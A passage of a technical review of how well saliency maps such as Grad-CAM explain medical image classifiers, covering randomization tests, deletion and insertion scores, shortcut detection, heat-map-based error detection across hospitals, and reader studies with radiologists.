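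Their other objection is that a correct map should not always change completely. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower layers intact, and places with strong activations there tend to keep a strong influence on the output. Suppose the last feature maps have a value of 10 at one position in one channel and 1 at another position in a second channel. If we replace the final layer's weights with random ones from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the position with the value of 10 still contributes more, in absolute size, 94% of the time. This objection is weaker against the conclusions of Arun and colleagues, who randomized every layer before deciding.

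In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the top of their two networks. When they randomized the final layer, the average rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the vision transformer. When they also randomized the last block, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154. They conclude that both networks pass the test and that the maps depend on what the networks learned.

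The result for DenseNet-121 is almost guaranteed, because Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of the last feature maps, and the weights in that sum come from the layer that the team randomized. The transformer passed even though Chapagai and colleagues distrust Grad-CAM on that network, so passing the test establishes little. The maps depend on the trained weights, but they may still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

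### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion test the map against the network's own behaviour. For deletion, software ranks the patches of an image by saliency, removes them from the most to the least salient, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map ranks the patches correctly, the probability should fall early. For insertion, the software starts with an empty image and adds the patches in the same order, so the probability should rise early. If $p_k$ is the probability after step *k* of *K*, the usual summary is the area under the curve,

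$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A faithful map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area, but the two measures can conflict when the image contains redundant evidence. For example, the classifier described earlier outputs 1 if it detects a chest tube or a pocket of air, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its input is an image of four patches showing the tube, the air, healthy lung and background.

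| Order of the patches on the map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, air, lung, background | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Air, lung, background, tube | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Lung, background, tube, air | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The map that ranks the air first and the tube last gets the best possible insertion area, since the air alone is enough for a positive output. But its deletion area is as bad as that of the map that starts with healthy lung, because the tube keeps the output at 1 until the last step. If a paper reports only one of the two scores, its ranking of the methods could depend on which one it reports.

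The test also requires removing a patch by replacing its pixels. As with occlusion, the probability may fall because of the replacement pixels rather than the loss of the original ones.

### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a Medical Slice Transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested the maps on 116 scans. They replaced patches with a value darker than anything in the test set ("black"), a value brighter than anything in it ("white"), or the darkest value in the same scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but stops the transformer from using the patch.

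The table gives the deletion area, averaged over the three classes, for a random order and four saliency methods. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, weighted by gradients. Grad-SAM also weights attention by gradients but does not trace it through the layers. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

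| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM is only 0.008 better than a random order with black patches, but 0.176 better with attention masking. HiResCAM is slightly worse than random with black patches. The black patches themselves probably disrupted the network, which could lead a researcher who used only that method to conclude that all these maps are nearly worthless. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, although it works only on transformers.

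They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed. Their figures support a narrower claim. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM are the best two in every column, and HiResCAM is the worst of the four methods in every column. The leaders do change places, but their 95% intervals overlap each time. With attention masking, for example, the intervals are 0.318 to 0.355 and 0.314 to 0.358. (The scores of another method, GMAR, are inconsistent. For the same attention-masking test, one table gives 0.412 and another about 0.446, which would move it from just ahead of HiResCAM to behind it.)

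The ranking of the leading methods also depended on the metric. Grad-CAM had a larger insertion area than gradient attention rollout (0.637 against 0.621), but gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions, which involve only the brightest parts of the map (0.110 against 0.117).

Whether a map is specific to one class made a larger difference. Plain attention weights give the same map for benign and malignant, while Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each. To compare them fairly, the team averaged the gradient-based maps over all the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's plain attention, so much of its lead had come from using a map made for the class that the test measured.

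The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not matter in principle, because a map should show how a classifier reaches its output whether the classifier is good or poor. The ranking might still differ for a more accurate network.

### Rankings on other networks

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Barekatain and Glocker applied deletion and insertion to four kinds of vision transformer. ViT is the standard design, DeiT learns partly from a convolutional network, DINO learns from unlabelled images before fine-tuning, and Swin computes attention within small windows. They fine-tuned each one to classify microscope images of blood cells and ultrasound images of the breast. Each table cell gives the score for Grad-CAM, then for gradient attention rollout.

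| Network | Blood cells, deletion | Blood cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

Grad-CAM outperforms gradient attention rollout in ten of the 16 comparisons in the paper's tables, ties in one and does worse in five, although the paper claims that it is consistently better on all four networks. It does worse on deletion for ViT and Swin in both datasets. Grad-CAM is clearly better on DeiT and DINO, but a hospital with a Swin network could not assume that it would be better there too.

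Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest network to explain, because Grad-CAM scores best on it. Comparing networks this way is riskier than comparing methods on one network. Networks differ in their initial confidence and in how they react to missing pixels, and both affect the area under the curve even if the maps are equally faithful. Scores for removing pixels in random order would show much of that difference, but the study does not report them.

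A larger benchmark supports the suspicion that a saliency method that works well on one network may work poorly on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several families of transformer, using the same data and settings throughout. They studied general computer vision, not medical images. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest on localization for convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention.

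Two problems from the medical studies also appear in the benchmark. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced bounding boxes with pixel-level outlines, they found that Grad-CAM's high localization scores came largely from boxes that were too easy to hit. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers without gradients, gave consistently stable maps that localized poorly. One of their faithfulness measures hardly distinguished the methods. If a hospital replaces a DenseNet with a transformer, the earlier evidence about its heat maps may no longer apply.

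### Classifiers with a known shortcut

Deletion tests measure how a network's output changes when the image is damaged. If researchers already know which feature a classifier relies on, they can check whether the map highlights it.

Saliency maps helped to expose a shortcut in the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks were trained on collections in which the radiographs with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. They did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals, as one would expect if they had learned to recognize the source. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and other areas outside the lungs.

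Several things made the shortcut easier to find. A marker is small, sits away from the lungs and has no medical meaning, so a bright spot on it is hard to attribute to disease. The researchers were looking for shortcuts and had evidence from other hospitals that something was wrong. Besides using saliency maps, they trained generative networks to turn COVID-negative radiographs into positive-looking ones and examined what changed.

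In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined a harder task, discovering an artefact from the explanations without knowing about it beforehand. They planted artefacts such as a text tag or a blurred background in the training images, which included hand radiographs, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. The methods they tested were ineffective at this task, especially when the artefact was hard to see, like the blur. Some saliency maps also appeared to show reliance on an artefact that the network did not use. A method that follows edges could easily produce this error, because a text tag has sharp edges.

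The blur points to a limit that better saliency methods would not remove. A heat map can only answer with a place, and some shortcuts have no particular place. Suppose one hospital's radiographs are brighter overall, and a classifier uses nothing but the average brightness of the *n* pixels:

$$z(x) = \frac{a}{n}\sum_i x_i.$$

The derivative is *a*/*n* at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel the value $a\,x_i/n$, so its map is a copy of the radiograph in different colours. Both maps are mathematically correct, but neither would lead a developer to think of brightness. From the second, a developer might conclude that the classifier relied on the bones.

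A developer can also miss a visible, local shortcut, such as a chest tube, if a coarse map highlights it together with the disease, or if none of the patients whose maps they check have the tube. They are more likely to notice the shortcut if they check maps from many patients, including some who have the suspected shortcut but not the disease. They can confirm a suspicion by removing the feature from the image and checking whether the score changes.

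### Training the network to produce better maps

When a saliency map exposes a shortcut, one possible remedy is to train the classifier until its maps land on the disease. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using masks drawn by experts to train networks to ignore features outside the relevant region. Accuracy improved on test images from a different distribution, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the saliency maps moved into the masks. The team suggests that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a location in the image.

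In October 2026, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues examined faithfulness itself in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, keeping each patient's slices together when they split the data. One version used the usual training loss, and the other added a term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, which does not use tumour outlines.

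The extra term rewards maps that move with the image. If *T* flips or crops an image *x* and *g*(*x*) is its Grad-CAM map, then *g*(*T*(*x*)) should match *T*(*g*(*x*)), and should match it better than the maps of other images in the same batch do. With cosine similarity "sim" and a constant τ, the loss for image *i* is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

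This formula has no term for the tumour or for how the class score changes when part of the image is missing, so a map that always followed the edge of the skull could also have a low loss.

The table gives averages over five splits of the patients. The third row is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the tumour outline. The last row comes from a version of deletion that removes whole superpixels and is scored so that higher is better.

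| | Usual training | With the consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Superpixel removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores improved, on average, for all three tumour types. One faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization is not evidence of greater faithfulness. They did not measure whether the maps had become more consistent, which was the purpose of the extra term, and they trained with a single random seed.

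ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps before computing the class score, so moving an activation from one grid position to another leaves the score unchanged. Each position also responds to a wide area of the slice. Training could therefore shift the map's bright patch towards the tumour while the network still used tissue around it. The study did not test whether this happened.

Other tissue might have helped the network classify the tumours. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. The results for pituitary tumours seem to fit. With the usual training, the brightest point fell on the tumour in only 7% of cases, but removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability almost immediately, giving a deletion area of 0.07. Taken at face value, these results mean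 that the maps missed the tumour because they accurately showed the network using something else.

The insertion scores suggest another explanation for the low deletion area for pituitary tumours. The insertion area for these tumours was also low, at 0.43, while meningiomas had high areas for both insertion (0.96) and deletion (0.69). This pattern would arise if the network tended to classify any incomplete image as a meningioma. Removing almost any pixels would then sharply lower the probability of a pituitary tumour, so the low deletion area would not show whether the map identified the pixels the network used. Removing pixels in a random order would distinguish the two explanations, but the study reports no such control.

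## Whether a map reveals a wrong prediction

Even a heat map that faithfully shows what a classifier used may not help a clinician decide whether the prediction is wrong. It helps only if the clinician can tell maps of wrong predictions from maps of right ones without already knowing the correct answer.

### Ranking positive calls without the answer

Software flags a finding when the classifier's probability exceeds a threshold. Some flags are false alarms, and in daily use no expert label shows which. The hospital can still give each flag a score that should be higher for correct flags than for false alarms, and ask a radiologist to recheck the lowest-scoring flags. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a stricter version called selective prediction, in which the model withholds any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold.

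The classifier's own confidence is the obvious number to use for separating right flags from wrong ones, because it comes with every prediction. A measurement from the heat map is useful only if it adds information beyond that confidence. To compare the two, researchers can calculate, for each, the probability that a random right flag gets a higher number than a random wrong one. This is also an AUROC, but it measures how well the number separates right flags from wrong ones instead of patients with the disease from patients without it. Suppose three right flags have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong flags have 0.7 and 0.5. The right flag has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.83. A number unrelated to correctness would score 0.5.

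Chapagai and colleagues made this comparison with the same DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 networks whose hit rates were well below the radiologists'. They tested the networks on 21,834 radiographs from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Each network made one decision per finding on each radiograph, with 12 findings for the NIH and Hanoi images and eight for the Stanford images, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

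Wrong flags were common, making up 64% of DenseNet-121's flags at NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The kinds of error also differed between hospitals, because the thresholds the team had tuned on NIH images did not suit the other sites. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 did fairly well at ranking patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) above those without it, with an ordinary AUROC of 0.83. But it flagged only one of the 121 cases there, compared with 42% of cases at NIH. A warning attached to each prediction would be most useful at a site like this, where the thresholds do not suit the images.

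### Anatomical enrichment

To rank flags by their maps, the team had to reduce each map to a single number that needs no expert annotation. They chose anatomical enrichment, the same measure of concentration on the chest that they used to compare Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. If $L(u)$ is the map's value at pixel *u*, *R* the chest region and Ω the whole image, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\in R} L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}.$$

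Suppose the chest fills half of a radiograph and receives 80% of the attribution. The enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, out of a maximum of 2 for this image. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. A uniform map puts 50% of its attribution on the chest in this image and 64% in a more tightly cropped one, but its enrichment is 1 in both.

A segmentation network outlined the lungs and heart, and the team drew a slightly enlarged region around them. At each site, this region contained on average between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had annotated. A map that highlights disease will therefore nearly always score well, but so will one that highlights the wrong lung or the part of a chest tube inside the chest. High enrichment is a weak form of plausibility because it rules out little more than a map that is brightest over a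 marker in the corner of the film.

Most of DenseNet-121's maps passed this weak test whether or not the flag was correct. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of flags had enrichment below 1.

### Enrichment against confidence

The team measured confidence by the margin, the distance between the probability *p* and the finding's threshold *t* on the logit scale:

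$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.79 at a threshold of 0.2, but only 0.41 at a threshold of 0.5. The table compares how well the margin and the enrichment of the Grad-CAM map detect errors among flagged findings, measured by AUROC.

| Site | DenseNet-121, margin | DenseNet-121, enrichment | ViT-B/16, margin | ViT-B/16, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
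| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The margin identifies wrong predictions only modestly well, but it does better than enrichment in every row of the table. Enrichment was clearly informative only for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi (95% interval 0.586 to 0.649). For the transformer at NIH, the effect was statistically significant but too small to be useful.

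In Hanoi, 57 of every 100 DenseNet-121 flags were wrong. Of the 50 flags with the largest margins, 21 were wrong, compared with 25 of the 50 with the highest enrichment and about 28 of 50 chosen at random. At NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Grad-CAM's weaknesses do not explain these results. The team also calculated enrichment from the smaller sets of LIME and SHAP maps. For DenseNet-121, LIME scored 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP scored 0.454 and 0.556. Both scored higher in Hanoi, as Grad-CAM did. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site, which is reassuring because Grad-CAM is a doubtful method on that network.

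### Adding the map to a confidence score

A weak signal can still be worth having if it catches errors that confidence misses. The main test of Chapagai and colleagues, which they specified in advance, therefore combined several signals in a logistic model:

$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1\hat m + \gamma_2\hat g + \gamma_3\hat E\big).$$

σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, *g* is the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the radiograph and for its mirror image, and a hat marks a signal rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them unchanged to the other half and to the two outside sites. This imitates a supplier calibrating an error detector before shipping it. The table shows how much including enrichment in the model changed the error-detection AUROC, with 95% intervals.

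| Site | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) | +0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Stanford | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| Hanoi | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

The largest gain was about 0.005. No interval extends beyond 0.0104, so the paper rules out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, enrichment made the detector for DenseNet-121 significantly worse.

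In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's margin alone scored 0.685. Adding mirror-image agreement brought the score down to 0.669, and adding enrichment as well brought it down to 0.646. Each extra signal that the team had calibrated at NIH lowered performance, so the problem comes partly from taking any fitted combination to a new hospital, and not only from heat maps. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain MRI, notes more generally that methods for deciding when to defer to a clinician fit their scores on data similar to the data they will be used on.

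### Why the relation changed between hospitals

Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because its weight, fitted at NIH, had the wrong sign. Among NIH flags with similar margins and mirror-image agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted weight was negative (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the detector penalized flags that were more likely to be right. The paper calls this a reversal, which is a strong word for a change from almost no relation at NIH, where the interval for enrichment alone (0.468 to 0.502) includes chance, to a moderately useful one in Hanoi.

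Much of the change probably came from case mix, meaning which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often each kind of flag was wrong. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) has 1.4. Within either finding, enrichment is then useless. Two hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind:

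| | Enlarged heart, right / wrong | Infiltration, right / wrong | Error-detection AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 / 70 | 40 / 60 | 0.45 |
| Hospital B | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 0.80 |

In hospital B, enrichment seems to detect errors well, but it only identifies which finding the network flagged. A hospital could get the same information from the name of the finding.

The real data fit this explanation. When the team calculated the AUROC for each finding separately, the median for DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. The flag counts also support it. Infiltration had some of the least concentrated maps, with a median enrichment of 1.33 in Hanoi. DenseNet-121 flagged it on 195 Hanoi radiographs, but only 58 in the set had it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. Enlarged hearts had the most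 concentrated maps, at 1.94, and made up 15% of the flags in Hanoi and 3% at NIH. If most of those flags were right, these two findings alone would raise the pooled AUROC.

Differences in labeling and in the direction of imaging may also have contributed. Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the text-mined labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. The Hanoi images were all taken from back to front, while almost two in five of the NIH test images were taken from front to back.

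The team then refitted the weights with labels from each hospital, an exploratory analysis added after the planned tests. In Hanoi, enrichment now had a positive weight (0.348), but the gain for DenseNet-121 was only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. That is less than one might expect from a signal that scored 0.618 alone and was almost unrelated to the margin. A small benefit is still possible, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to get it, and it could use the same cases to correct the thresholds that missed nearly all the oedema at Stanford.

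Case mix can also hide changes in the maps. Across all findings, the median enrichment of DenseNet-121's flags hardly differed between NIH and the other two sites. Within findings, it was lower at Stanford for five of the six that the team could compare, and lower in Hanoi for four of ten. For the transformer, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but not to tell whether the predictions have become less reliable. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at an outside site while calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the finding is present, got worse. A hospital that monitored only the maps would have missed this decline in calibration.

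### Plausible maps of false alarms

Confident false positives usually rely on strong evidence from within the chest. For example, a classifier may mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. A completely faithful saliency map can then look like the map of a correct prediction, because the error is in how the classifier interpreted the fold.

For networks such as DenseNet-121, the class activation map only rearranges the evidence already in the class score. Enrichment can still differ from confidence because it depends on where the evidence lies rather than how much there is. Among flagged findings, the correlation between enrichment and margin was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction. Enrichment therefore provided separate information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

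A map can highlight a real abnormality even when the network has named the wrong finding. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps with radiologists' boxes around the findings, a stricter test than whether the attribution falls inside the chest. The maps came from three networks run on VinDr-CXR images: DenseNet-121, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, and a Swin transformer. In one group of false positives, the network had named the wrong finding on a radiograph that contained another abnormality. The maps for these errors put 9.8% more of their attribution on the real abnormality than a calculated chance level. A radiologist who saw real disease under the bright patch could easily take it as support for the wrong diagnosis.

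The boxes were not a clear standard for correct predictions either, since even the best of the three networks had only 15.3% of its attribution inside the box when it was right. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with a box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their evidence comes from one dataset, and their selection of predictions excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. Their DenseNet-121 also narrowly failed a weight-randomization test.

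Saporta and colleagues suggested that maps may be safer to use when the classifier is confident, because overlap with the expert outline (IoU) rose with confidence. But over all ten findings, a probability higher by 0.5 went with an IoU higher by only about 0.05. More importantly, a clinician with a new patient has no expert outline and so cannot calculate IoU. If high confidence does mean a better-placed map, the clinician learns this from the probability, and the overlay adds nothing further.

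The link between confidence and location may not hold for other kinds of model. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models that answer written questions about a radiograph, and covered the annotated region to see whether the answer changed. Among correct answers, every model that used the image was on average less confident when its answer depended on that region than when it did not. These models' outputs differ from those of the classifiers here, but the result is a reason not to treat high confidence as a sign that a model used the diseased area.

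### Missed findings, where the map helped

The results differed for findings that the classifier did not flag, where an error is a missed finding. DenseNet-121's missed findings had more concentrated maps than its correct negatives. With low enrichment treated as the sign of an error, as usual, the error-detection AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are far enough below 0.5 that high enrichment could be a useful warning instead. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the classifier detected evidence in the chest but not enough to reach the threshold.

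The margin captures most of this already, since a near miss is close to the threshold by definition. With weights fitted at NIH, enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. After refitting at each site, the gains were larger:

| Site | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | +0.030 (0.020 to 0.041) | +0.052 (0.028 to 0.078) |
| Hanoi | +0.024 (0.018 to 0.029) | no gain reported |

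This is the only setting in the study where a heat map clearly improved on the model's confidence for detecting wrong predictions. The improvement depended on local labels, because the weight that worked for DenseNet-121 was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi but almost zero at NIH. A concentrated map was a reason to doubt a negative prediction, which is the reverse of what a clinician would expect. Nobody would see these maps if the software draws them only for the findings it flags.

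In their audit, Zain and colleagues also found misses with well-placed maps. They call a miss "attentive" if the map covers the annotated finding and "blind" if it does not. For the Swin transformer, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. The enlarged hearts are weak evidence, however, because even a box placed at the same position in every image locates them.

### How far the negative result reaches

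Few studies report that heat maps help to detect errors, and the benefits they report are small or concern a different task. Ademola and Bodhani (2026), in *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, combined the quality of explanations with confidence to decide which cases to pass to a human. According to Chapagai and colleagues, the gains were marginal and came from a single dataset. Other work they cite uses explanations to detect that a whole set of images has changed, or that an image is unlike the training data, but neither method shows which prediction is wrong. In a small reader study, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), maps made radiologists more sensitive to pneumothorax but did not automatically warn them of wrong predictions.

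The evidence against using heat maps to detect errors relies heavily on one summary measure, enrichment. Enrichment does not account for how many bright patches there are, where in the chest they lie, or whether they match the finding's usual position, so a map for an enlarged heart that highlights the top of a lung would count as plausible. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between saliency methods, which was large in their data, might give different results from enrichment. They did not test attribution methods designed for transformers.

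Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The NIH labels were mined from reports, which affects both the error count there and the weights the team used at the other hospitals. Stanford supplied only 480 DenseNet-121 flags, and most results for single findings have intervals about 0.2 wide. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

A radiologist may also notice things that no single number captures, such as a bright patch over a healed rib fracture that the classifier mistook for a nodule. The team did not run a reader study, so their results apply to automatic error detection and don't show how well a radiologist could spot errors using the same maps.

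## Effects on clinicians and the evidence needed for clinical use

Testing whether heat maps improve radiologists' decisions requires an experiment that compares radiologists who see only a classifier's prediction with radiologists who see both the prediction and the map. Clinicians who see both often do better than clinicians working alone, but the prediction could account for all of the improvement.

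### Accuracy with and without a heat map

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade diabetic retinopathy on 1,796 retinal photographs. The doctors worked either unaided, with a chart of the classifier's predicted grades, or with both the chart and a heat map. The table gives their average results for detecting moderate or worse disease, with 95% intervals.

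| | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3 to 86.5) | 87.5% (85.1 to 89.9) | 88.7% (84.9 to 92.5) |
| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9 to 97.4) | 96.1% (95.5 to 96.7) | 95.5% (94.8 to 96.1) |

The prediction accounts for 8.1 of the 9.3 points gained in sensitivity. The heat map adds the other 1.2 points and lowers specificity by 0.6 points, but both differences are small compared with the intervals. If they are real, and a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, the heat maps would help the doctors catch about one more patient and cause about five more false alarms.

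Sayres and colleagues found that assistance with heat maps made exact grades more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without. One possible reason is that software usually stretches each map to the full colour range, so even a healthy retina gets a bright spot. Both kinds of assistance also slowed grading, although readers sped up with practice, most when they had heat maps.

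*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an abstract with slightly different counts, gives more detail on patients with the disease. Nine readers chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the prediction, and 61.5% with both the prediction and the heat map, each plus or minus about 5.5 points. The heat map helped when the classifier was unsure, when the image was poor, and in advanced disease with signs that readers often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. Doctors have to search the image in such cases, so a heat map may help more than it does on a typical photograph.

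Jin and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans when they asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their experiment is summarized in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the classifier's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing it were for the worse. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study of 16 orthopaedists in which heat maps did not improve on predictions alone, and another of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer in which more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

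The same review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved diagnostic decisions. That count includes Jin's experiment, where nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, so it overstates what the explanations contributed. The review's 51 studies were also mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians.

### A favourable trial with 113 radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) did isolate the effect of the heat map in a larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 radiologists in the United States to see either a classifier's score or the same score with a heat map. Each radiologist read 50 CheXpert radiographs, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1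 to 8.3).

Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came entirely from the images without one. Specificity follows from the other two numbers:

$$\text{specificity} = 2\times\text{balanced accuracy} - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity was 67.8% with the score alone and 77.2% with the heat map. On the 43 radiographs without a lesion, the average radiologist raised about 14 false alarms without heat maps and 10 with them. This reduction is useful because each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

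Surprisingly, the benefit appeared for lung lesions, the finding on which Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists in Saporta's study. These maps may have been better, or the radiologists may have felt more comfortable agreeing with a score that came with a picture. Showing a third group maps from a network with random weights could have distinguished between these explanations. If those maps had improved accuracy equally, the information in the real maps could not have been the cause.

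The test also differs from clinical work in that the radiologists took about ten seconds per image and answered a single yes-or-no question, with lesions on 14% of the images. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, the small reader study mentioned earlier, likewise found a benefit on one narrow task.

### Reliance on wrong predictions

Average accuracy can rise even while people accept more of the classifier's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues report how often the radiologists, and 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards in a parallel experiment, followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. The table converts these figures to the shares of correct and wrong predictions that participants followed. The last column is the difference between the two shares, which would be 100 points for someone who followed every correct prediction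 and no wrong ones.

| Group | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |

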